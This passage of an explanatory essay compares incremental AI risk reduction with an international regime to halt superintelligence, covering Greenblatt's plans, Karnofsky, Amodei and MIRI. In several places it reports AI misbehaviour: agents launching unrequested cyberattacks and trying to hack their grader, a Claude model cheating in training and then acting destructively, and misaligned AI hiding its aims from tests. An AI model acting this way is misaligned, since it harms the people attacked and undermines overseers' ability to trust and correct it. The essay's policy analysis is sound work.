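# Incremental AI risk reduction and ambitious international regulation as strategies against AI catastrophe

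## The two strategies and the risk they address

Incremental risk reduction and ambitious international regulation are two strategies for preventing a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters of the first try to lower the chance of catastrophe through separate steps that are each possible with existing political will, such as a company testing its models more thoroughly before release or a legislature passing a modest reporting law. Supporters of the second want a binding agreement between states, with inspection and enforcement, that stops anyone from building the most dangerous AI until its developer can show that the risk is very low. The two camps mostly agree about the danger but disagree about how much of it can be removed and whether work on one strategy helps or hinders the other.

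### The risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. An AI catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. It could come from deliberate misuse, such as someone building a biological weapon with AI help, or from a war between great powers. But most of the argument over strategy concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

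By 2026 there were concrete examples of misalignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recounts how a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the grader that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues that a more capable swarm with a similar degree of misalignment could have done catastrophic damage.

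Politicians use these terms loosely, which can mislead. In the summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which also covers AGI. The White House goes further, now using "super intelligence" for AI in general. It said the American and Chinese presidents had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government still used "AI" in its statement on the meeting, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

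### Why caution is costly

A frontier company is one that trains the most capable AI models of its time. If such a company holds back a finished model for six months to study it, it may lose customers and investors to a rival. Everyone, including rivals, shares the gain in safety, and that gain may be lost if a rival releases an equally dangerous model. So every company can prefer that all of them be careful and still find it expensive to be careful alone. The amount of money at stake makes this worse. In a January 2026 essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported, Amodei put the money to be made at trillions of dollars a year and called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization will struggle to restrain it at all.

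States face the same problem, but with military power also at stake. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," as quoted in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that when the heads of the largest American AI companies endorsed a slower pace that month, David Sacks, a former Trump official, and others replied that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. Amodei concedes part of this. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because beyond that point Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead.

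A developer's lead is the time its nearest competitor would need to catch up. With a six-month lead, a developer can spend up to six months on safety and still be first. Without a lead, it would fall behind by doing this unless the competitor slowed down too.

### What each strategy counts as success

Incremental risk reduction treats that budget as roughly fixed and tries to spend it well. Its usual tools are evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities and behaviour), modest laws, and safety frameworks (published policies in which companies say which safeguards they will apply as their models become more capable). An international regime aims to enlarge the budget. If every state able to build superintelligence has accepted the same limit and can check that the others comply, none falls behind by waiting.

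The strategies also differ in how they judge residual risk, the chance of catastrophe that remains after a measure has taken effect. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and better testing and security would reduce it to 15%. An incrementalist would consider this an enormous achievement, because few other actions could reduce a risk of human extinction by five percentage points. Someone who holds out for a high safety standard could accept the same estimates and still conclude that nobody should yet build a system with a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe. A high standard also shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who must show that the risk is very low before going ahead. Under most modest rules, a developer may go ahead unless someone finds a problem.

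### Scope, strictness and political will

Whom a rule binds (one company, one country or many countries), how strict it is, and how much political will it takes to adopt are separate questions. People in this debate often conflate them, speaking as if "national" meant modest and "international" meant strict.

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency has written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements to the same effect, but its prohibitions would be US law only, so a laboratory in Shanghai could carry on as before. There is little political will even for these national measures.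 Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on far less sweeping rules.

Two days later the United States and China reached a weak international agreement. They set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* channel (2026) reported that the two sides would also speed up work on military crisis communications. Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what anyone may build. The agreement cannot have taken much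 political will, since Trump, according to Roll Call, repeated at the United Nations that same week his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Even a full treaty can leave countries free to develop superintelligence. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, commits its parties to assess the effects of AI on human rights and democracy, but it leaves out national security and defence and does not ban superintelligence.

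A strict rule generally takes more political will to pass than a lax one, but a rule that covers more countries can be easier for some people to accept. Casar told reporters, according to Roll Call, that some people in the technology industry object to a mandatory pause in the United States without an international agreement. Such an agreement would need Beijing's consent as well as Washington's. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, also does not fit neatly into either camp. He declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar ban and asked for "a more measured approach", but three weeks earlier he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi.

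### Greenblatt's scale of plans

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, made the best-known attempt to order strategies by political will. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he considers what the best available plan would be at each level of will. Each lower level leaves less time for safety work.

| Plan | Political will | Time for safety work | What happens with it |
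|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Extensive investment in safety while AI capability rises slowly and under control |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1–3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading company is willing to spend its own lead | 2–9 months | Rapid work on misalignment, then a possibly "janky" handoff to AI systems |
| D | A small team inside a company that is largely unwilling | No agreed delay | The team uses limited compute (computing power) to lower the risk and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
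| E | Almost none | None | The priority is to create political will |

In the lower rows, a handoff means that people turn over safety research, and eventually much else, to AI systems they have reason to trust. The less time people have before the handoff, the weaker those reasons will be.

An abstract of the post gives Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover, which range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. These estimates are one forecaster's judgments and have no experimental support. Even Plan A, with ten years of well-funded work and cooperation between the great powers, would by his estimate leave a higher risk than any ordinary safety regulator would accept.

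One might expect someone with these estimates to tell everyone to work on Plan A. Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go to Plans C and D, and that the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. A little arithmetic shows how both halves of that can be reasonable. The overall risk is the sum, across the plans, of the probability that the world ends up in each plan times the risk of takeover under it:

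R = p(A)·r(A) + p(B)·r(B) + p(C)·r(C) + p(D)·r(D) + p(E)·r(E)

Campaigning for an international regime changes the p's. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A lowers R by 0.01 × (0.75 − 0.07), or about 0.7 percentage points. Safety work inside companies changes the r's, and a given reduction in r lowers R more when the plan is more likely. If Plan D had a 40% chance of happening (a figure chosen only for illustration), work that made it two percentage points safer would lower R by 0.8 points. These effects are similar in size, so the comparison depends on how hard each change is to achieve. Supporters of the two strategies disagree largely about this difficulty.

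"Plan A" is both a category and part of the title of a specific proposal. In Greenblatt's scale, it covers any scheme with strong international cooperation and years of time for safety work. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, published one such scheme, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its six authors propose a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence to 2040. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, names Greenblatt among the people behind the proposal, which explains the overlap in names. From here on, "the AI 2040 plan" means the proposal and "Plan A" means the category.

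The AI 2040 plan also shows how differently the two strategies treat political will. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the plan a wish list, and Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, stress that it is not a prediction. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. An incrementalist would instead start with what the audience is likely to accept.

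### Who advocates what

The table sorts the main advocates by what they have publicly asked for. Some, most obviously Greenblatt, would support proposals in more than one row.

| Strategy | Advocates | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental risk reduction | Greenblatt; safety teams at frontier companies | Better safety work within the lead and the resources that companies already have |
| Pacing: slower gains in capability, without a halt | Amodei, with public support from the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind | Outside evaluators inside companies, then coordination among democracies, then with rivals |
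| Strict national law | Sanders and Casar | A US ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until rules exist |
| International regime | The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and their co-authors at the AI Futures Project | A binding halt, or a verified slowdown, that includes both the United States and China |

### Chronology

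- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time.
- September 2023 to May 2024: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a first safety framework.
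- November 2025: MIRI's governance team published the text of a draft international agreement to hold off superintelligence until developers can build it safely.
- July 2026: The AI Futures Project published the AI 2040 plan.
- August 2026: Sanders called on AI companies to pause development, after Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all reported incidents in which their models went rogue. By then more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies wanted the US government to back an international effort to pace AI, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026).
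- 12 September 2026: Amodei published his essay on pacing. Within nine hours Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed its direction, by Berkowitz's account. Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down.
- 23 to 26 September 2026: Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, and the United States and China announced their dialogue.
- November 2026: Amodei followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for AI legislation.

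## The case for reducing risk step by step

Most people who favour small steps think that the outcome is still open and that ordinary effort can change it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic full-time in 2025, set out this view in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023). He chose "playbook" over "plan" because a plan suits goals like starting a company, which won't happen by default and requires several specific things to go right. He believes humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety never grows beyond its 2023 size and never makes a surprising discovery. In *Success without dignity* (2023) he puts that chance at more than 10%. He doesn't find the figure reassuring, but it means that safety work can build on an existing chance of success.

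Karnofsky therefore looks for work that helps a little if it goes fairly well, helps a lot if it goes very well, and helps even if people neglect everything else. The four kinds he names are alignment research, standards and monitoring, successful but careful AI companies, and information security.

### The four interventions

Alignment researchers try to get AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. In training, developers reinforce behaviour that looks good to the model's human or AI supervisors. If a model can score better by deceiving its supervisors, training may teach it to deceive. Karnofsky thinks that modest progress in checking a model's work, for instance by having AI systems debate each other in front of a judge, could remove enough opportunities for deception to align the first systems of roughly human ability. A very large success would be a cheap method that also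 works on systems far beyond human ability. Even careless companies could afford to use it, so aligned systems might come to far outnumber misaligned ones.

Some evidence suggests that small fixes can work. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), describes an experiment in which Anthropic told a Claude model not to cheat and then trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. The model cheated, and then began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. Anthropic fixed this by telling the model that it was welcome to cheat because cheating would help the researchers understand their training tasks. But Amodei thinks there are probably a vast number of problems like this, and that developers may discover some of them too late.

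Karnofsky imagines a rough voluntary standard. If a model seems able to copy itself and survive on its own outside the company, the company may not deploy it or train a much larger one until outside experts have tested its security and it has explained publicly why it believes the model is aligned. In his scenario, several leading companies sign up, and those that don't start to look odd and have more trouble attracting staff and customers. Karnofsky admits it is "squishy", because a company can choose a lenient auditor or abandon the standard. It still makes careless development more embarrassing and creates a financial reward for anyone with a good approach to alignment.

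If this goes very well, a profession of auditors and test designers would develop around the rule. Governments would hire them and copy their methods when they decide to regulate. The United States would then enforce those regulations abroad, using anything from threats of sanctions to cyberwarfare. A voluntary pledge could therefore lead to limits as strict as a treaty's, although one country would impose them on the rest.

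A careful AI company could fund safety research, try out practices that rivals can copy, and give safety-minded people experience that later makes them influential elsewhere. With a lead of several months, it could put its first human-level systems to work on alignment before anyone caught up. Karnofsky calls helping such a company the trickiest item on his list and the one with the worst downside. Outsiders can't easily tell whether its leaders deserve trust, and until AI is dangerous, those leaders can always argue that they must move fast to stay relevant. He discloses that his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic and owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

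Information security, the last of the four, would protect a finished model from theft. In 2023, Karnofsky thought that a small number of very good security people could make theft difficult and unreliable even for a state. He has since become less sure that preventing such theft should be the first priority in security. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post about Anthropic's revised safety framework, he writes that he now has a better sense of how hard it is to keep out the strongest attackers.

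The claim that each intervention helps even when the others go badly is more convincing for some interventions than for others. A cheap, general alignment method would help almost regardless of what else happened. But a careful company's six-month lead is worth very little if a rival steals its model in the first week. Karnofsky himself describes a very large success in security, a facility secure enough to hold a misaligned AI more capable than people, as somewhat far-fetched.

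His optimism also depends on rejecting three common arguments for expecting disaster: that AI will quickly surpass its supervisors, before anyone has aligned a human-level system; that even human-level AI will tend to develop ambitious aims of its own; and that a few misaligned systems could cause a catastrophe even if aligned ones greatly outnumber them. He considers each plausible but less than 50% likely. But the chance that at least one is right could be much higher. If each independently had a 40% chance of being right, it would be 78%. Any one of them would make success harder, though perhaps not impossible.

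### What one more step is worth

How much a small step matters depends on how bad the situation is to begin with. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is

p = 1/(1 + e^x)

where x is the amount of safety effort and e is about 2.718. All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Nobody has measured safety effort in these units or shown that the risk follows this curve. Zero marks the amount of effort at which catastrophe and survival are equally likely, so a negative x means less effort than that.

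| Safety effort (x) | Risk now | Risk after one more unit | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 98.2% | 95.3% | 2.9 |
| −2 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 15.0 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 26.9% | 23.1 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 4.7% | 7.2 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.1 |

One unit of effort cuts the risk from 50% to 27% in the middle of the curve, but only from 98.2% to 95.3% at the pessimistic end. The same work is therefore about eight times as likely to prevent a catastrophe in the middle.

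Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, places humanity at or beyond the pessimistic end of the curve. In his "Death with Dignity" post, published on 1 April 2022, he put the chance of survival so close to zero that doubling it would still round to 0%. He suggested judging a project by how much it raises the log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of catastrophe. In the formula above they equal e^x, so their logarithm is x, and one unit of effort multiplies the odds by about 2.7 wherever one starts. By this measure, a step counts as much at the bottom of the curve as in the middle. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky, accepts the goal of raising the log odds but calls the talk of dying with dignity demotivating and depressing.

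Karnofsky has the same curve in mind but starts higher on it. "We aren't stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve," he wrote in *Success without dignity*, and so every bit of improvement helps. At his lower bound of a 10% chance of survival, one unit of effort would raise the chance to about 23%, a gain of 13 points. The same effort would add fewer than three points to a 1.8% chance. He and Yudkowsky could therefore agree exactly on what a piece of safety research achieves and still disagree about whether it is worth much.

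The initial level of risk also affects the choice between small steps and an international regime. For example, small steps might add one unit of effort for certain, while a political campaign has a 10% chance of adding six units and otherwise achieves nothing. If the risk starts at 50%, the certain unit removes 23 percentage points and the campaign removes 5 on average. If the risk starts at 98.2%, the certain unit removes 2.9 points and the campaign removes 8.6 on average. So a pessimist has good reason to attempt the campaign and an optimist has good reason to choose the certain unit, even if they agree about the campaign's chances.

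When the risk is very high, steps also depend on one another. Starting from 98.2%, four successive units lower the risk by 2.9, 7.2, 15.0 and 23.1 percentage points. The early units are valuable mainly because they increase the effect of the later ones, so they achieve little if nobody supplies those. For anyone who shares Yudkowsky's estimate, this undermines the idea that one intervention can do much good while the others fail.

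Few people are sure where on the curve they are. Someone might be 90% confident that the risk is 98.2% but see a 10% chance that it is 50%. For that person, one unit of effort removes about 5 points of risk on average, and almost half of that reduction comes from the case they consider unlikely. Yudkowsky is suspicious of such reasoning because he has seen people start by betting on a hopeful possibility and end up assuming it is true. That is a fair warning about human psychology, but it doesn't make the calculation wrong.

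Safety effort might instead achieve nothing until it passes some threshold. Karnofsky said in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he doesn't think about the problem this way, as a choice between dramatically better safety measures and near-certain disaster. He gives reasons to doubt that such a threshold exists but doesn't rule it out, and it is hard to see how anyone could in advance.

### Why start with imperfect rules

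Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that waiting until AI can meet a high safety standard could take decades. Nuclear regulators in the United States can quantify the risk of a few specific accidents, such as damage to a reactor core, and drug regulators can ask for trials with predefined measures of health. Nobody can collect similar data on AI systems that don't exist yet, and once they do exist the danger may already be serious. Some people conclude that AI development should wait until risk management matures, and others that regulation should wait. Karnofsky would rather companies adopt rough safety practices now and revise them often, the way they already release and improve their products.

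He admits that governments can't work this way as easily, because every amendment to a law is a new political battle. He suggests laws that make companies publish their risk practices and submit to outside audits but leave the details open. He also suggests government institutes with skilled staff and few powers, which later governments can strengthen or weaken.

By 2026 Karnofsky distrusted strict commitments more than he had before. He says he wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain" and places no value on business goals for their own sake. He worries that if a measure burdens a company heavily but improves safety only slightly, safety staff will spend their time on compliance, other employees will follow the letter of the rule and ignore its purpose, and people will come to resent safety work in general.

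He also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer make a good case that its model's risk is low, but can't convince others that the risk is high. He expects AI companies to be in this zone for a long time. A high safety standard would halt development there, because it requires the developer to prove safety. Karnofsky thinks a company that halted alone would probably be seen as raising a false alarm. He concedes that slowing down might be right for Anthropic if everyone else could be relied on to do the same, but he finds that implausible, which is his main objection to a strict common rule.

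### The race to the top

Amodei believes that competition can partly make up for the lack of a law that makes AI companies careful. In his November 2026 essay, he describes a "race to the top", in which one company's good example leads its rivals to improve. He doesn't mean that a safe company should rush to build powerful AI before an unsafe one does.

When a company adopts a responsible practice and becomes known for it, skilled people who care about the practice choose to work there. Amodei says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of them for such reasons, and that he asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. They can't hire the people they want without it. Customers and the media sometimes apply the same pressure.

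Publishing a safety technique also helps it spread, because rivals can then copy it easily. Amodei gives the example of Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which uses a written document of values to guide a model's training, and says other companies have since adopted elements of it. When a company publishes what went wrong with its models, rivals know what to look for in their own, and outsiders can better judge the whole industry.

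This plausibly explains how practices spread when they are visible and require little sacrifice, but the evidence comes mostly from Amodei himself, who gives no figures on how many companies changed their practices or by how much. It is less clear that the mechanism works for practices that require a large sacrifice, such as a delay that uses up a company's lead. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis from a British research centre, Anthropic's main reason for changing its safety framework in February 2026 was that it would fall behind if it slowed down to implement safeguards and others didn't. Amodei writes that the least responsible company can still endanger everyone, and he sees legislation as the only solution to that.

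The strongest objection is that a company has to stay near the front of the race to have this influence, and staying there speeds up the race. Amodei accepts this tension, since a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but its lead also accelerates the field. He replies that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading, and that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He concedes many mistakes but says the record validates the strategy overall.

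Karnofsky gave a different answer in 2023. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction*, he argued that a careful company would hardly speed anyone up if it never released anything more advanced than its rivals had already released. He also argued that most people pushing AI forward don't believe in the risk of extinction, so they wouldn't slow down just because worried people stayed out. The first point is hard to apply to Anthropic in 2026. In June of that year its chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that its Claude Mythos Preview model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". A company in that position has to show that its good influence outweighs the acceleration. Amodei's claim that Anthropic has reduced the total risk remains a judgment about his own company, because nobody can observe what would have happened if it had never been founded.

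### Whether authoritarian states would stop

Amodei's other reason for working step by step is that he doesn't believe a general halt is possible. He argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, mostly data and a great deal of computation, so if one company declines to build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democratic world stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He doesn't see how anyone could persuade them to stop, because the technology has enormous economic and military value and there is no meaningful way to enforce a halt.

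He proposes denying them advanced chips and the machines that make chips. This might slow them by a few years, which democratic countries could use to build AI more carefully. Laws and industry standards would restrain competition among companies at home.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about enforcement. If each side could check what the other was doing, a government might agree to stop because its rival had stopped too, without relying on goodwill. Designers of inspection schemes dispute Amodei's premise for this reason. His own proposal also gives them some support, because export controls can work only if advanced chips are hard to make and governments can influence where they go, and an inspection scheme could use the same facts. His argument is therefore stronger against expecting China to stop voluntarily than against a deal that includes checks.

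By November 2026, Amodei had made proposals for pacing and also wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He still called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Better inspection wouldn't change his view that stopping or pausing is undesirable, because he thinks AI will bring great benefits and companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

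### Whether regulation will come by itself

An incrementalist also has to decide when to ask for stronger laws. In January 2026 Amodei wanted governments to intervene "as surgically as possible". Badly aimed rules can waste time on tests that don't improve safety, and the resulting ridicule would make the next law harder to pass. He therefore favoured laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices and report incidents. If these disclosures revealed more specific dangers, legislators could write stronger rules against them.

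Within five months Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. In a June essay he called for binding regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for cyberattack ability, help with biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei added that much more aggressive measures may become necessary if AI comes to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft. This is how supporters intend the step-by-step approach to work, with rules growing stricter as the danger becomes clearer. But the approach needs legislators to react in time. In the same essay Amodei worried that the first government actions were at least a year behind the technology, and noted that Congress can take several years to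 act.

In 2023, Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that many stories of AI catastrophe wrongly assume that society will ignore the danger. Governments were already responding while AI was still fairly harmless and had tiny economic effects: President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, Britain had held a safety summit, and Congress was holding hearings. Barnett expected the rules to become stricter as AI became more capable, whether or not AI safety advocates pushed for them. He concluded that these advocates should therefore spend their effort on making the rules good.

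Barnett feared hasty and badly designed AI laws more than inaction. His example of such a failure was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which Congress passed with strong support from both parties. The act's ban on breaking digital locks applied even to people who infringed no copyright, and some critics say this discouraged legitimate cryptography research. Barnett gave a 60–90% probability that by 2035 the United States would adopt safety regulations with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models.

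Three years later he looks partly right. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI companies to be transparent about safety. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Amodei wrote a year later that AI's opportunities, no longer its risks, were driving many political decisions. In September 2026 the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, described governments as mostly "debating, drafting and waiting" while reports of AI agents doing things nobody had asked for increased sharply. He found the United States still hands-off and Europe rethinking its AI Act.

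Barnett's deadline is nine years away, so his forecast may yet come true. His claim that regulation comes by default has held up less well. Anthropic and other safety advocates campaigned for the state laws, so those laws are poor evidence of what would have happened without a campaign. Barnett was right that the quality of rules deserves attention, but that doesn't mean advocates can assume the rules will be passed.

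### Resilience

Karnofsky and Amodei both expect AI to far exceed human ability, perhaps soon. One can favour gradual measures without sharing that expectation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. Their view builds on *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world and are still "normal" in their sense.

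Kapoor and two colleagues chart people's views of AI on two axes: how seriously they take its potential to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new ability and its effects. They place many AI company heads in the corner for people who take the technology seriously but disregard the obstacles. They put some of the industry's fiercest critics there too, because these critics focus on slowing capability gains as the main way to keep society safe. The opposite corner is for people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. The researchers want more people to fill the missing quadrant by taking both the technology and the obstacles seriously.

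Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast may expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease quickly. A sceptic may answer that clinical trials take years however fast AI finds new drugs. They agree with the sceptic about the trials, and ask whether regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe.

They apply the same approach to danger. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on aligning every model or keeping the best ones out of the wrong hands. They favour a wide range of defences, and call resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these. For example, a hospital that can work without its computers for a week will suffer less from a cyberattack, regardless of whose AI carried it out. Its managers can prepare for this without permission from Beijing,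 Washington or any AI company. Much remains to be done. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks.

This makes resilience perhaps the purest form of incremental risk reduction. Each improvement works separately, and many would be worth having even if AI progress stalled. Resilience is most useful against harms that people can survive and repair. A misaligned superintelligence might leave nobody able to recover. Kapoor and colleagues don't assume such a system is coming.

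They do take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI still. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected leading AI agents' papers. Models change fast, so the three researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly. Amodei, who sees AI write much of the code for its successors at Anthropic, thought in January 2026 that the current generation might build the next autonomously within one or two years.

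Amodei also gives a reason to doubt that society could rely on good AI systems to hold bad ones in check, as Karnofsky and some advocates of resilience might hope. He points out that companies share many training methods, so their safeguards could all fail in the same way at the same time. In fields such as biology, where attack may be easier than defence, a few misaligned systems could do great damage even if most others remained trustworthy.

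## The case for an international regime with a high safety standard

People who want an international regime doubt that separate small steps can add up to enough safety in the time available. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI developers may build superintelligence soon.
2. Nobody can yet show that it would be safe.
3. Learning how to show this may take many years.
4. No company or country can wait that long alone.
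5. So the limit has to bind everyone who could build it.

The case for an international regime with a high safety standard requires only a serious chance of disaster, not certainty, and the view that nobody should take such a chance with everyone else's life.

### Whether superintelligence is near

Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, according to the July 2026 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He bases this partly on the length of the coding tasks that AI can finish alone, which has grown exponentially for years. This evidence is becoming harder to interpret because the best models are now too capable for the test that the evaluation group METR uses to measure that length. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which presents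 MIRI's draft agreement, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite median expert forecasts between 2028 and 2033 for the automation of AI research.

Many people don't believe that superintelligence is coming soon. Zvi Mowshowitz calls this the strongest and loudest objection to the AI 2040 plan, and in some ways the best. Some of these critics point to radiologists, whom AI was supposed to replace but didn't. The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees more deeply. He doesn't think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. If he is right, society might be able to contain even a badly misaligned system, and the case for a regime would be much weaker no matter when superintelligence arrives.

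### Proving safety, and how long it may take

Few people claim that anyone can yet show superintelligence would be safe. A model's behaviour depends on as many as trillions of numerical weights set during training, and Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can adjust those weights by hand to give a model a particular goal. Developers haven't even solved much easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers. David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, writes in *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* that testing AI is "largely a matter of vibes". No set of tests could show that a system which passed them wouldn't go rogue. Karnofsky, from the other camp, concedes much the same when he describes a "grey zone", but he disagrees about what a company should do while it is in that zone.

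There is less agreement about how long the work will take. Scher and colleagues think it could take decades, though they concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. Kokotajlo finds it absurd to think it could be done in three months. A misaligned AI that understands its situation may hide its aims until it no longer needs to, so developers can't rely on finding each fault in a test and fixing it. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could finish even in a decade, but he thinks a few years might be enough with help from a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person.

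The main objection to a long halt is that AI might do the safety research. OpenAI's disbanded Superalignment team aimed to make this happen, and Anthropic's alignment researchers still do. Scher and colleagues at MIRI reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that building stronger ones to help would be dangerous. Developers would also need to either align the AIs doing the research or get useful work out of misaligned ones. Scher and colleagues concede that the plan might work, but they call it an irresponsible gamble because nobody has good grounds for confidence in it.

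### Whether anyone can wait alone

Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Both periods are far shorter than the decades that the research may need.

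A US-only slowdown could achieve more than this if, as Kokotajlo says, Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. He now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. That might extend the six months, but China could still start to innovate once it had caught up. A unilateral pause seems unlikely to last for decades.

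Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that countries don't have to race to build AGI. The winner of an ordinary arms race gains power, but he calls the AGI race a suicide race because a country that can't control what it builds loses by finishing first. On this view, a Chinese project gives the United States no reason to start its own. He thinks even people who fear permanent dictatorship more than extinction shouldn't want anyone to build AGI without a convincing way to control it. In his view, the United States and China could instead develop powerful AI tools that they can control, and go on deterring each other as they do now.

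Tegmark's argument suggests that governments that understood the danger of losing control of AI would stop building it by themselves. This is convincing if loss of control is nearly certain. If the chance is 10%, a president might think the potential gain justifies the risk, especially if a rival seems ready to take it anyway. Krueger accepts this difficulty. He doesn't think alignment is doomed, so he believes AI could give one country control over the future. He therefore finds it hard to imagine a stable peace unless governments are confident that their adversaries aren't building such AI in secret, which explains why governments that understood the danger would still want a binding agreement.

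### Why MIRI's team accepts only a halt

MIRI's governance team compared the main alternatives in May 2025. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. (This is Peter Barnett, not the Matthew Barnett who expected regulation to come by itself.)

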